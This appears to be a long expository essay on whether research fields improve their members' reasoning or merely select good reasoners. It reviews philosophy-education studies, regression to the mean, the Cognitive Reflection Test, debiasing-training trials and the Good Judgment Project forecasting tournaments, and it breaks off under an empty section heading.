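# Does a research field improve its members' reasoning or merely select people who already reason well?

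## The question and how to tell improvement from selection

Members of some research fields score higher than other people on tests of reasoning. Training in the field may have improved their reasoning, or the field may have attracted and kept people who already reasoned well, in which case the training explains little of the difference.

Philosophy is a clear example. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) reanalysed a survey in which 678 adults worked through logic puzzles and trick questions and rated their own open-mindedness. Among people with bachelor's or master's degrees, those who had studied philosophy outscored those who had studied other subjects on all three measures, by margins that psychologists conventionally call large or very large. The gap disappeared among people with doctorates and professional degrees, but philosophers,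 physicians and lawyers at that level all scored near the top of the scales, which left little room for a difference. Nick Byrd, who ran the original survey, recruited people through philosophy blogs and an online research platform, so part of the gap may reflect who chose to take the survey.

Several things could produce such a gap, and they can all operate at once. People who already reason well may be more likely to enter the field, because they enjoy it or because admissions committees pick them. This is a selection effect, a difference between members and outsiders that existed before the members joined. Attrition can then raise the average without changing anyone if weaker reasoners leave sooner than strong ones, or lower it if the strongest leave first, say for better-paid work. Training and practice may permanently change how members reason, which is a treatment effect. Members may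 also reason better only while they work under the field's rules, colleagues and incentives, which is an environment effect. For example, a chemist may check every calculation in a laboratory where a colleague will check it again, but check nothing at home.

Among survey respondents who had not studied philosophy, those with a bachelor's degree scored lower on open-mindedness than those with some college education and no degree. Prinzing and Vazquez offer two guesses. Graduates may feel educated enough to stop revising their beliefs, which would be a harmful treatment effect. Or college may open people's minds only while they attend, which would be an environment effect. The group without a degree also includes both current students and dropouts, so its make-up may explain the difference. The survey measured people only once, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

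A field can also reach better conclusions than outsiders without improving any member's reasoning. Critics catch errors that the person who made them would have missed, and division of labour lets the people best placed to answer a question work on it. The norms that the sociologist Robert Merton described for science would operate largely at this collective level. Prinzing and Vazquez cite research finding that people reason better in groups, and they use it to cast doubt on an encouraging result about argument mapping, a technique in which students draw diagrams of how the claims in an argument support one another. Teachers of argument mapping usually have students work together, so the gains may come from the group work rather than the diagrams.

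The distinction matters most to a growing field. A field whose advantage comes from selection will lose it by admitting people faster than it can find good reasoners, however well it teaches them.

### Dividing up the gap

The standard way to separate improvement from selection in a gap between two groups comes from economics. Angrist and Pischke's *The Experimental Ideal* introduces it with an example about hospitals. In a 2005 American health survey, 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health about 0.7 points worse, on a five-point scale, than 90,049 people who had not. This is more likely because ill people go to hospital than because hospitals make people ill, and the treatment may well have helped them.

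For a research field, imagine two scores for each person. Y₁ is the score the person would get after joining the field, and Y₀ is the score the same person would get without joining. Nobody ever observes both. Let D = 1 stand for members and D = 0 for outsiders, and let E stand for an average. Then:

E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1] + (E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0])

In this equation, the observed gap equals the treatment effect on members plus the gap that would exist had nobody joined. "Treatment" here means anything that joining does to a person's score, whether it lasts or not, so it includes environment effects. In the hospital case, the second term makes the treated look worse and can be big enough to hide a real benefit. In a research field, it probably makes the members look better.

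Suppose the members of a field score 1.0 standard deviation (SD, a measure of the usual spread between people) above the public. On their first day, all entrants averaged 0.7 SD above the public, and those who later stayed averaged 0.8. Selection at entry then accounts for 0.7 of the gap, attrition for 0.1, and change since joining for 0.2. If the current members had never joined, they would still score 0.8 SD above the public. If a quarter of the entrants left, the leavers must have averaged 0.4 SD above the public on arrival, well below those who stayed.

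This comparison works only if the cohorts are alike and comparable outsiders did not improve over the same years. If the first-day scores come from this year's entrants but the members joined twenty years ago, a change in admissions standards will look like a change in members' reasoning. If the outsiders gained 0.2 from age or ordinary work, the field added nothing.

Even then, the 0.2 still combines the effects of treatment and environment. To separate them, a researcher has to test people away from the field, or follow those who leave and compare their scores with their own earlier ones. The 0.2 also describes only the people who joined, and Angrist and Pischke point out that a treatment can affect different people differently. Philosophy may improve the reasoning of people who already like arguing about definitions and do little for everyone else, so the effect measured on today's members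 doesn't reliably predict the effect on a much wider intake.

### What each kind of study can separate

What Works Growth's *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (2016) ranks study designs from 1 to 5 by how well they isolate the effect of a programme. This British centre reviews evidence on local economic policy, but the ranking also applies to studies of research fields.

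| Design | Rank | What it separates | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of members and outsiders at one time | 2 or below | Nothing: it gives the total gap | Selection, attrition, treatment and environment |
| Before-and-after testing of members | 2 or below | Change since joining from the level at entry | The field's effect, ageing, practice at the test, luck in the first score |
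| Before-and-after testing with a comparison group | 3 | Members' change from the change that outsiders also show | The field's effect and any difference in how fast the two groups were already improving |
| Natural experiment | 4 | The effect of joining from selection, for the people whom the event or rule affected | Treatment and environment |
| Randomised trial | 5 | The effect of the programme from selection | Treatment and environment, unless testing continues after the programme ends |

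Comparing groups at a single point in time is easy, so the literature contains many such comparisons. Researchers often try to separate improvement from selection by testing people when they begin training, and these tests can reveal an advantage that already exists. For example, students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already do better than the general public on trick questions.

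A before-and-after comparison needs to test the same people both times. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf has argued that philosophy majors rank higher on tests taken after college than their pre-college tests would predict, and that studying philosophy must therefore have helped them. Prinzing and Vazquez reject this inference because the two groups contain different people. The pre-college figures combine students who plan to major in philosophy with those who plan to major in religion or theology. Some of the students who plan to major in philosophy change their minds, many eventual majors had no such plan at eighteen, and only some graduates take the later tests. These differences in who is tested could change the ranking even if nobody improved.

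A researcher with a comparison group can subtract whatever change outsiders also go through. This accounts for the simplest form of selection, in which the groups differed at the start, but not for groups that would have changed at different rates anyway. For example, eighteen-year-olds who choose philosophy might have become more reflective whatever they studied.

A related method adjusts statistically for the starting score. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) explains that schooling, family income and parents' education have had most of their effect by the time a student reaches college, so the starting score already reflects them, along with influences that nobody thought to measure. If self-selection fully explained philosophy majors' higher scores, they should score about the same as other majors after the adjustment. However, the study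 used the SAT, an American college entrance exam, for the starting score and the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, for the final score. The LSAT has a section on logical reasoning and the SAT doesn't, so the adjustment could miss differences in logical ability that students already had when they started college.

A natural experiment is an event or rule that assigns people to different conditions for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a lottery for oversubscribed places. A fellowship with a strict cut-off mark comes close, because luck largely decides whether a borderline applicant gets in. Any later gap between those who narrowly got in and those who just missed must therefore come mostly from the fellowship. This comparison doesn't show how the fellowship affected applicants far above the cut-off.

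A randomised trial deliberately creates the comparable groups that a lottery creates by accident. Running one on whole careers is nearly impossible. Prinzing and Vazquez observe that few first-year students would let a coin flip choose their major, and that asking them to do so also raises ethical problems. What Works Growth's *Quick-scoring guide for the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* lowers a trial's score by one level if the randomisation failed, if dropouts distorted the comparison, or if the control group received the training. Two severe failures lower the score by two levels.

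The ranking measures how far to trust a study's result, but not how relevant that result is to the question here. A trial of a one-hour lesson can score a 5 and still provide little evidence about the effect of ten years in a field, while a study that follows students for four years may score only a 3 but be much more relevant.

### Regression to the mean

Any test score reflects both ability and luck, such as a good night's sleep, a familiar question or a correct guess. People picked for a very high score were, on average, lucky that day. When they retake the test, their luck is usually more ordinary, so their average score falls towards that of the group they came from. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens even when nobody's ability has changed.

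Suppose a programme admits applicants who averaged 1.5 SD above the rest on an entrance test, and scores on two sittings of the test correlate at 0.8. If the programme has no effect, the admitted group should average 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 SD above the rest on a second sitting, so the programme will appear to have reduced their lead by 0.3 SD. Similarly, if a remedial course with no effect admits people who averaged 1.5 SD below the mean, they should average 1.2 SD below it on a second sitting, and the course will appear to have raised their scores by 0.3 SD.

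*Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* explains that regression to the mean grows as the first score gets more extreme and as the test gets less reliable. It can be very large when two measures are weakly correlated. In an illustration from *Regressive research*, a paper on studies of unconscious mental processes, the lowest-scoring quarter of cases on one measure averaged −1.28 SD on that measure but only −0.35 SD on a second.

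The usual way to account for regression to the mean is to use a control group. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies* gives a medical example. Patients seek help when their symptoms are at their worst, so most would improve anyway, and a placebo group improves along with the treated one. The difference between the two groups then excludes the improvement that would have happened anyway. But this requires that both groups entered the study in the same way, which is not true of members of a field and members of the public.

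An unreliable first test especially distorts comparisons that adjust for its scores. Suppose members truly stand 0.8 SD above outsiders both before and after their training, so the training did nothing, and scores from the two sittings of the test correlate at 0.8 within each group. Adjusting for the first score removes only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 SD of the later gap. The remaining 0.16 SD looks like a treatment effect but comes from selection. A small adjusted advantage is therefore weak evidence that training improved reasoning, unless the first test was very reliable.

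### What counts as reasoning

The most common measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short problems that Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In the best known, people have to work out the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball together cost $1.10 and that the bat is a dollar more expensive. The answer that first comes to mind is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. The test is meant to measure the ability or disposition to question the first response that comes to mind. People who got the bat and ball problem wrong did not notice any difficulty. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who got it right guessed 62%.

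Frederick gave 3,428 people a three-question test. A third answered none correctly, and 17% answered all three correctly. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged 2.18 correct answers, and students at the University of Toledo averaged 0.57. Universities admit students partly on closely related abilities, so few people would attribute the whole difference to teaching.

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures reflection, but it also measures a good deal of mathematics. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that it was only a mathematics test, and then joined Frederick and others to find out. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 4,407 people who took an eight-item CRT and eight ordinary mathematics problems. Scores on the two correlated at 0.75, but the CRT was the better predictor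 of how people handled trick questions without any mathematics in them, and the worse predictor of plain numeracy. When the researchers told participants which answers were wrong and let them try again, the average CRT score rose only from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so most of the wrong answers remained wrong. Because the CRT partly measures mathematics, a field that screens its entrants for mathematics will look reflective before it has taught them anything.

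The items are also well known by now, and *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* treats familiarity as a weakness of the test. This is a problem for before-and-after studies, whose participants see the same trick twice. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* mixed the three problems with simple word problems of similar length, in the hope that students would not remember the trick.

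Other studies use bias tasks, which check whether something irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number or the wording of a choice, sways a judgment. Logic tests measure whether people can tell what follows from given premises. For example, if some red things in a box are square and some square things are large, it does not follow that some red things are large. Forecasting studies compare the probabilities people state with what later happens, so they are the hardest to fake and the slowest to score. Researchers usually measure open-mindedness with questionnaires. In the survey that Prinzing and Vazquez reanalysed, people rated how far they agreed with statements such as that new evidence should change a person's mind. Anyone trained in a field that values open-mindedness knows which answer to such a question sounds best.

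With the partial exception of forecasting, all of these measure people who know they are being tested. *Good Thinking or Gut Feeling?*, a paper on traders, bankers and people outside finance, draws on a distinction between a person's best possible and typical performance, and notes that the two are only weakly related across many domains. A researcher may solve every puzzle in a test and still accept a convenient result without enough scrutiny in everyday work.

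Research output and honest conduct are indirect signs of reasoning. Output depends on money, equipment, collaborators and the choice of a tractable problem, so a mediocre reasoner in a rich laboratory can outpublish a better one elsewhere. Honesty concerns what people do with what they know, and a skilled reasoner can use that skill to cheat. Honesty and reasoning are somewhat connected, though. Frederick mentions an experiment in which people could earn $20 by answering six trivia questions correctly and were asked not to look at the answers. Those who had wrongly said that the ball cost ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem were significantly more likely to look.

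## Trials of teaching people to avoid biased judgment

Debiasing training is instruction or practice meant to reduce a known error of judgment. Randomised trials of this training can show whether teaching alone improves reasoning. On average, the training improves reasoning slightly.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Across the 41 studies in the main estimate, training reduced biased answers by an average of 0.26 SD (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). An effect of that size would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained students, instead of 50%. Philosophy graduates' lead over other graduates was large by psychologists' conventions, meaning at least about 0.8 SD. An average programme would account for at most a third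 of such a lead, though the tests differ and a degree lasts much longer than a training programme.

The true average may be lower. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported the trial, such as losing track of participants who dropped out. They also found some risk of publication bias, meaning that trials in which the training failed may not have been published.

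Some errors were easier to reduce than others. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the reviewers' informal account of the project, reports that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a press release about the review, suggests this is because people mostly remember the occasions when they were right, which feedback would correct. Training hardly reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. This is a problem for anyone hoping to train researchers, since confirmation bias is probably the bias that matters most in research. Yet two of the best-known studies of debiasing training report reducing it, both with the same computer game.

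### How the game works

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared a computer game lasting about an hour with a half-hour instructional video. An American agency that funds research for the intelligence services paid for the work and chose the biases. The first of two experiments dealt with confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (believing that one is less biased than one's peers) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character while ignoring their situation).

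In the game, the player searches for a missing neighbour whose employer, a drug company, has committed fraud. Each of the three levels follows the same steps:

1. The player makes choices that tend to bring out the biases, such as deciding how to test a suspicion.
2. Experts then define each bias, suggest ways to avoid it and describe professionals who fell for it, such as the intelligence analysts who concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.
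3. The player gets personal feedback on how biased each of those choices was.
4. The player solves practice problems and immediately learns which answers were wrong.

One type of problem concerns a cake that turned out well although the baker had used margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. The game teaches players to test whether the honey was responsible by keeping the margarine and brown flour and going back to sugar, rather than by giving in to the temptation to bake another cake with honey. A good cake without honey would show that the honey wasn't needed.

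Of the 243 people who completed the laboratory session, 196 took another test online eight weeks later. Overall bias scores fell by 46% immediately after the game and were still 35% below their starting level at eight weeks. The video reduced them by 19% immediately and 20% at eight weeks. A second experiment used a different game and video, aimed at three other biases. That game reduced bias by 32% immediately and 24% at twelve weeks, while the video reduced it by 26% and 19%.

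Morewedge and colleagues report that the game had an effect on confirmation bias of 1.09 SD immediately and 0.58 SD at eight weeks. These figures aren't comparable to the pooled 0.26 because they measure how much the same people changed between tests. At least some of the paper's effect sizes also divide the average change by the variation in people's changes instead of the usual spread between people, which can make an effect look much bigger.

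There was also no untrained group. Everyone got either the game or the video, so random assignment supports the claim that the game worked better than the video, but not that training caused the whole fall in bias. Some of the fall may have come from having taken the test before. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later they too were less biased, although the games had a larger effect.

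Right after the session, people who had watched the video recognised and distinguished the biases more accurately than people who had played the game, scoring 69 out of 100 against 59. But the players committed fewer of the errors. The members of a field may therefore all be able to name the standard biases without being any better at avoiding them.

### Whether the training lasts and transfers

For training to matter in a field, its effect has to last, and it has to transfer, meaning that people use what they learned on problems unlike the ones they practised. Korteling and colleagues searched for studies of lasting effects or transfer. They found only 12 articles that tested people at least two weeks after training, and 11 of those concerned games or videos. Only one measured transfer by their strict standard, which required researchers to observe real behaviour in a new setting without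 the participants knowing what was being tested. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that debiasing training substantially improves decisions in real life.

The only transfer study, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), used the game about the missing neighbour with graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered free training in managerial decision-making, and nearly all the students signed up for one of the sessions held over 20 days. In a regular class with a different teacher, they also had to solve a business case that wasn't listed in the syllabus. Only some of them had played the game by then.

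The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each student runs a car-racing team and must decide whether to race. The payoffs favour racing unless the engine is likely to fail. One graph shows past engine failures at different temperatures, with no obvious pattern. Another, drawn to a different scale, shows the races in which the engine held up. A student must compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold weather on race day. A student who wants to race and looks only at the first graph will find no evidence against racing.

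After the researchers excluded anyone who might have known the case, 290 students remained. Racing was the poor choice, and 72.2% of the 108 untrained students made it, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, so the trained students were 19% less likely to choose badly. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gave this figure as 29% when first printed, but the journal's abstract now gives 19%.

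In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. The training seems to have worked by reducing the effort students put into building a case for what they already wanted to do. Sellier and colleagues warn, though, that people may write down justifications they thought of only after deciding.

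Students chose their own sessions rather than being randomly assigned, so the more organised or more interested ones may have gone early and ended up in the trained group. Trained students averaged 2.44 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, against 2.18 for untrained students, a gap of 0.28 SD. Better reasoners may have signed up sooner, which would be a selection effect, or the game may have made its players more reflective. Students took the test only once, after the case, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

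To check for selection, Sellier and colleagues adjusted for reflection scores, grades, work experience, gender and command of English, and the estimated effect of training barely changed. They also found that neither reflection scores nor grades predicted who chose to race, so the trained group's higher reflection scores can't explain much of the result. An unmeasured trait, such as diligence, could still explain it.

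They also compared only students who had played the game shortly before or shortly after the case, since people who picked nearly the same date should be more alike. If selection were behind the result, the gap should have shrunk. It grew instead:

| Played the game within | Students | Untrained who raced | Trained who raced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days of the case | 94 | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| 2 days of the case | 75 | 76.0% | 48.0% |
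| 1 day of the case | 50 | 85.7% | 50.0% |

This is reassuring, but less so than three significant results might suggest, because the same students appear in more than one row. The percentages in the last row also imply that it contains only 14 untrained students, 12 of whom raced. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in that row runs from 6 to 54 percentage points.

The relative fall in poor choices was about 19%. Korteling and colleagues misread this figure as the share of participants who had shown transfer, and called that share too small to count as substantial. Around 28% of the untrained students withdrew from the race, and training could not have improved the decisions of students like them.

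Their other, better objection is that the game may have taught people only to look for disconfirming evidence when given a hypothesis to test, without changing the broader habit of interpreting and remembering evidence in one's own favour. They expect this on theoretical grounds, because they think many biases come from the way the brain links pieces of information, which no course can change. Some evidence counts against the narrowest version of this objection. Morewedge and colleagues measured confirmation bias with six kinds of problem, of which the game taught only three. Eight weeks later, players had improved at least as much on the untaught kinds as on the taught ones. The racing case also didn't tell students that they were testing a hypothesis, so they had to notice this for themselves. But the case involved only one decision, so it can't show how widely students would apply the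 lesson.

Experiments on logic problems have also had mixed results. In *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills (2021)*, students learned to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, then tried card puzzles that depend on the same logic but look quite different. They improved on the puzzles, but the gain was small. Some students got a hint that the earlier lesson was relevant, and some got a written reminder of its rules. Neither helped significantly, which suggests that the students had trouble applying the rules and not just remembering them. But the laboratory experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a small benefit from the hints. Also, every student received the instruction, so practice at the test may explain part of the gain.

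Part of the dispute is over what counts as success. That paper lists an earlier experiment by van Peppen, Verkoeijen and Heijltjes (2018) among the failures to achieve transfer. But in *Effects of Self-explaining on Learning and Transfer of Critical Thinking Skills*, they reported that scores on transfer problems rose after instruction and remained higher on a delayed test. An extra exercise, in which students explained their reasoning to themselves as they practised, did not improve transfer further. Whether the experiment succeeded therefore depends on whether one asks if students improved at all or if the exercise helped them transfer more.

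A trial with an untrained group had less encouraging results. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* randomly assigned 154 Hungarian students to one of two three-hour courses or to no training. The courses included practice in recognizing new situations with the same structure as a familiar error. According to Korteling and colleagues, four weeks later this practice had improved only a combined score for four statistical errors, and no single bias was lastingly reduced.

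### Analysts who were already less biased

To find out whether training helps a field's members, researchers need to test people who already do the work, not only students. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 71 analysts who had helped a European government assess dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents, more than half of the country's national risk analysts. The comparison group was 118 master's students in risk-related programmes. Both groups took a test, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, worked through the racing case together and then took a second test.

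Before the training, the analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students. The researchers had expected this on questions about national risks, but it was just as true of questions on other subjects. Both groups improved by similar amounts after the training, though neither came close to eliminating the bias. Even at their lowest, the average scores correspond to biased answers on about 35% of the questions for analysts and 45% for students.

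Heerma van Voss and colleagues take the analysts' initial advantage as evidence that experience and expertise reduce bias, but it could equally come from selection. A ministry chose these analysts, presumably in part for their judgment, and nobody tested them before they entered the profession. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, work experience and previous knowledge of biases, but this does not favour experience over selection. If years of work made people less biased, one might expect more experienced people to do better, yet work experience had no significant effect on the first test. However, the study had few analysts, and its students had worked for only a year on average, so it had little chance of finding such an effect even if one exists.

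The improvement is also hard to interpret because no group took both tests without the training in between, so practice could explain it. The researchers ruled out an easier second version as the cause by giving half of each group the two versions in reverse order. They note that the people who were most biased on the first test improved most, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. The second test followed the training almost at once, so the study didn't measure whether the analysts judged risks any better a month later. Fifteen of the 71 analysts did not provide usable answers on both tests, several because work kept them from one of the sessions.

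Analysts and students both still thought they were less biased than the average person, although this blind spot had shrunk slightly. Their opinions of their own bias were unrelated to how biased they were. The game had reduced the blind spot more, by 0.98 SD at first and 0.89 SD after eight weeks. Each player got feedback on how biased their own choices had been, while the analysts got a lecture and a group exercise. A professional who has taken a short course on bias may make fewer errors but remain just as confident of being less biased than other people.

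### A semester of practice

Much longer training seems to work much better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) followed 397 American university students through a semester, 113 in a critical thinking class that taught five rules of reasoning and 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. The rules were to avoid inferring a cause from a correlation alone, to expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, to ignore unrecoverable costs, to compare an option with its alternatives, and not to expect a run of luck to even out.

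The teacher first introduced each rule with a case so easy that almost everyone agreed about it. For example, someone opens one of three envelopes, finds five dollars and takes it without looking in the others. Then, in what Bishop and colleagues call the commitment step, students committed themselves to the rule, often in public, and learned a rhyme or slogan for remembering it, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls."

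The recognition step took up the rest of the semester. Students worked on many harder problems in which it was less obvious that a rule applied, with problems for different rules mixed so that they couldn't guess which one to use. Someone who sees at once that a headache remedy needs a control group may forget this when the subject is capital punishment. When students broke a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case and let them find the inconsistency themselves.

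In the tests, students read some facts and a conclusion, then rated how strongly the facts supported the conclusion on a scale from 1 to 7. In one item, the facts were that crime had fallen by 3% after Moldova passed a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had worked. On the item about unrecoverable costs, the trained students' average rating fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other students' average stayed at 5.5. Bishop and colleagues put the effects of the training at 0.91 SD for causation, 1.42 SD for regression to the mean, 2.01 SD for unrecoverable costs and 1.35 SD for neglected alternatives. The training had no significant effect on the fifth error, the gambler's fallacy, which few students committed in the first place.

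A class like this could simply teach students to distrust every argument on a test. To check for this, the researchers included two reasonable arguments. The trained students rated these only slightly lower than before, a much smaller change than for the faulty arguments.

Sixteen months later, the researchers invited everyone to answer new questions about the same five errors. Only 94 of the 397 students did so, 28 of them from the critical thinking class. The published effects for this group, between 0.83 and 1.06 SD, combine all three tests. The averages at 16 months alone imply gaps between trained and untrained students of about 0.6 SD for regression to the mean, 1.0 for causation, 1.3 for unrecoverable costs and 1.5 for neglected alternatives. These gaps are large for training that ended more than a year earlier.

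The follow-up is less certain because some students did not return, which seems to have changed the makeup of the trained group, at least on the item about unrecoverable costs. At the start of the semester, the trained students who later returned had averaged 4.8 on that item, compared with 5.4 for their whole class. The untrained students who later returned had averaged 5.6, about the same as their whole class. So some of the later gap between the groups on that item existed before the teaching began.

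Students also chose their own classes, and those who sign up for critical thinking may care more about reasoning well and might have improved faster anyway. That is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the two groups started with similar scores, and within a few months one group's scores changed a great deal while the other's stayed about the same.

A more serious worry is that the class prepared students for this particular kind of test. Each test had only one question per error, the first two tests used identical questions, and all three had the same format. One of the researchers taught the class, so students may have recognised what he wanted to see. At the follow-up after 16 months, they could still apply the rules to new examples when a familiar kind of questionnaire prompted them. Nobody knows whether they also ignored unrecoverable costs when deciding to drop a course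 or leave a job.

### Practice, feedback and simple rules

The more successful programmes teach a few simple rules that people already half accept, give them many varied problems to practise on, and tell them promptly when they have gone wrong. The reviewers who calculated the pooled estimate reached much the same view, comparing lectures on bias to swimming lessons on dry land. But trials that varied some of these features separately have had mixed results. Korteling and colleagues describe several that used another debiasing game. Playing it twice tended to reduce confirmation bias more than playing it once, but the extra session did not help with the fundamental attribution error. Whether feedback was immediate or delayed made no clear difference, and for the bias blind spot, players who got explicit feedback on their biases improved no more than players who didn't. Bishop and colleagues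 say they can't tell whether the practice, the public commitments, the slogans or the grades made the difference in the semester-long class.

Games do not always work better than other formats either. In one experiment that Korteling and colleagues describe, a game did no better than a slideshow, and in another, the games' advantage over a video was gone after 12 weeks.

Research work offers plenty of practice, but the feedback is often slow or missing. A scientist who continues a hopeless project because of the two years already invested may never learn that stopping was better. In the trials, someone had chosen each problem because a known rule applied to it, and that person knew the right answer. Forecasting tournaments, which have also tried training, are closer to real work because they score people's predictions of events whose outcomes nobody could look up in advance.

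None of these trials measured whether trained people did better research, or whether they kept their good habits when their colleagues had different ones. The success of a purpose-built course also doesn't show that a field's ordinary training teaches the same skills. The 284 students in Bishop and colleagues' comparison group were also studying philosophy, but after a semester of introductory philosophy or ethics, they were as likely as before to mistake a correlation for a cause or to keep spending on something because of what they had already spent.

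## Forecasting tournaments, where training and selection were both tried

In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, sponsored four years of tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Five university research groups competed in the first two years, and the Good Judgment Project, based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, won both times. Project members Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit five things for its success, including spotting talented forecasters and training them in probabilistic reasoning.

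The project tried both training and selection on the same pool of forecasters. It randomly assigned some to training and others to none, and it also picked out the best performers and followed them into the next year. The forecasters answered questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

The project recruited forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. In these respects they were already more like new entrants to a research field than like the public.

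### How the scoring works

The project used the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast added up over the possible outcomes. Scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who says an event is 90% likely. The forecaster scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

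The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely, and says so, has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 80% would worsen the expected score to 0.20.

Forecasters chose which questions to answer and when. Each forecast counted every day until the forecaster changed it or the question closed, and the project averaged the daily scores. Because some questions were harder than others, the researchers also calculated standardised scores, which compare each person with everyone else who answered the same question. Later disputes about the results were mainly about forecasters' freedom to choose questions and dates.

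### An hour of training

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) compared trained and untrained forecasters in all four years. The training was online and took about an hour at most. It taught people to use comparison classes (asking how often similar events have happened before), look at historical trends, average several estimates, use statistical models where these exist, and watch for common biases.

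In September 2011, forecasters in the project had to estimate the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best of them used past four-month periods as their comparison class. Such deaths had occurred in about 20% of those periods, so these forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without a death.

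In the first year, another group learned to imagine best and worst cases and to question their assumptions, much as intelligence analysts learn to do. Chang and colleagues found that this training worked about as well as the other course. The project merged the two courses in year 2 and added lessons on politics in year 3.

Trained forecasters did better every year. The first row below leaves out the group that learned to imagine scenarios, which improved by 11%.

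| Year | Untrained forecasters | Their average score | Trained forecasters | Their average score | Improvement | Gap in SD units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

The last column divides the gap in standardised scores by the usual spread between forecasters. Even the smaller gaps are slightly larger than the average effect of debiasing training in classroom trials, which was 0.26 SD. The tournament also measured these gaps over about nine months rather than at the end of a lesson.

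For year 4, the paper's text contradicts its tables. The text gives 131 trained forecasters an average standardised score of −0.01 and 102 untrained forecasters a better score of −0.08, which would mean that training made forecasts worse. The tables reverse these figures and the raw scores agree with the tables, so the text evidently has the two groups swapped.

A more serious problem is that Chang and colleagues analysed only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in the year, arguing that the others had probably not taken the task seriously. The training came before the questions, so it could have affected who passed 30. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones in year 1. The project's groups started that year with an average of 177 people. Chang and colleagues kept 152 people from the untrained group but only 119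 and 113 from the two trained groups. If these groups started at about the average size, the cut-off removed roughly a third of the trained forecasters and a seventh of the untrained. The trained groups could then look better just because they had lost more of their least diligent members.

This probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Each group began year 2 with slightly more than 200 people, so the cut-off removed hardly anyone, yet that year's gap was the largest of the four. The 2014 analysis also seems to have included nearly all of the 1,593 people who forecast by survey in year 1, and it found a clear benefit from training. The smaller gaps in years 3 and 4 are weaker evidence of a benefit.

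To find out which lessons helped, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters in year 4 to tick the principles behind each forecast they explained. Forecasts that cited comparison classes were the most accurate, with an average error score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 when trained forecasters ticked nothing and 0.49 for untrained forecasters. However, people may cite a comparison class mainly when a question has an obvious one, and such questions may be easier. The political lessons had no detectable benefit. Forecasts that cited "post-mortem analysis" were the least accurate, probably because people conduct post-mortems after getting something wrong. Only 580 of the 6,714 explanations from trained forecasters cited comparison classes.

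### Experience without instruction

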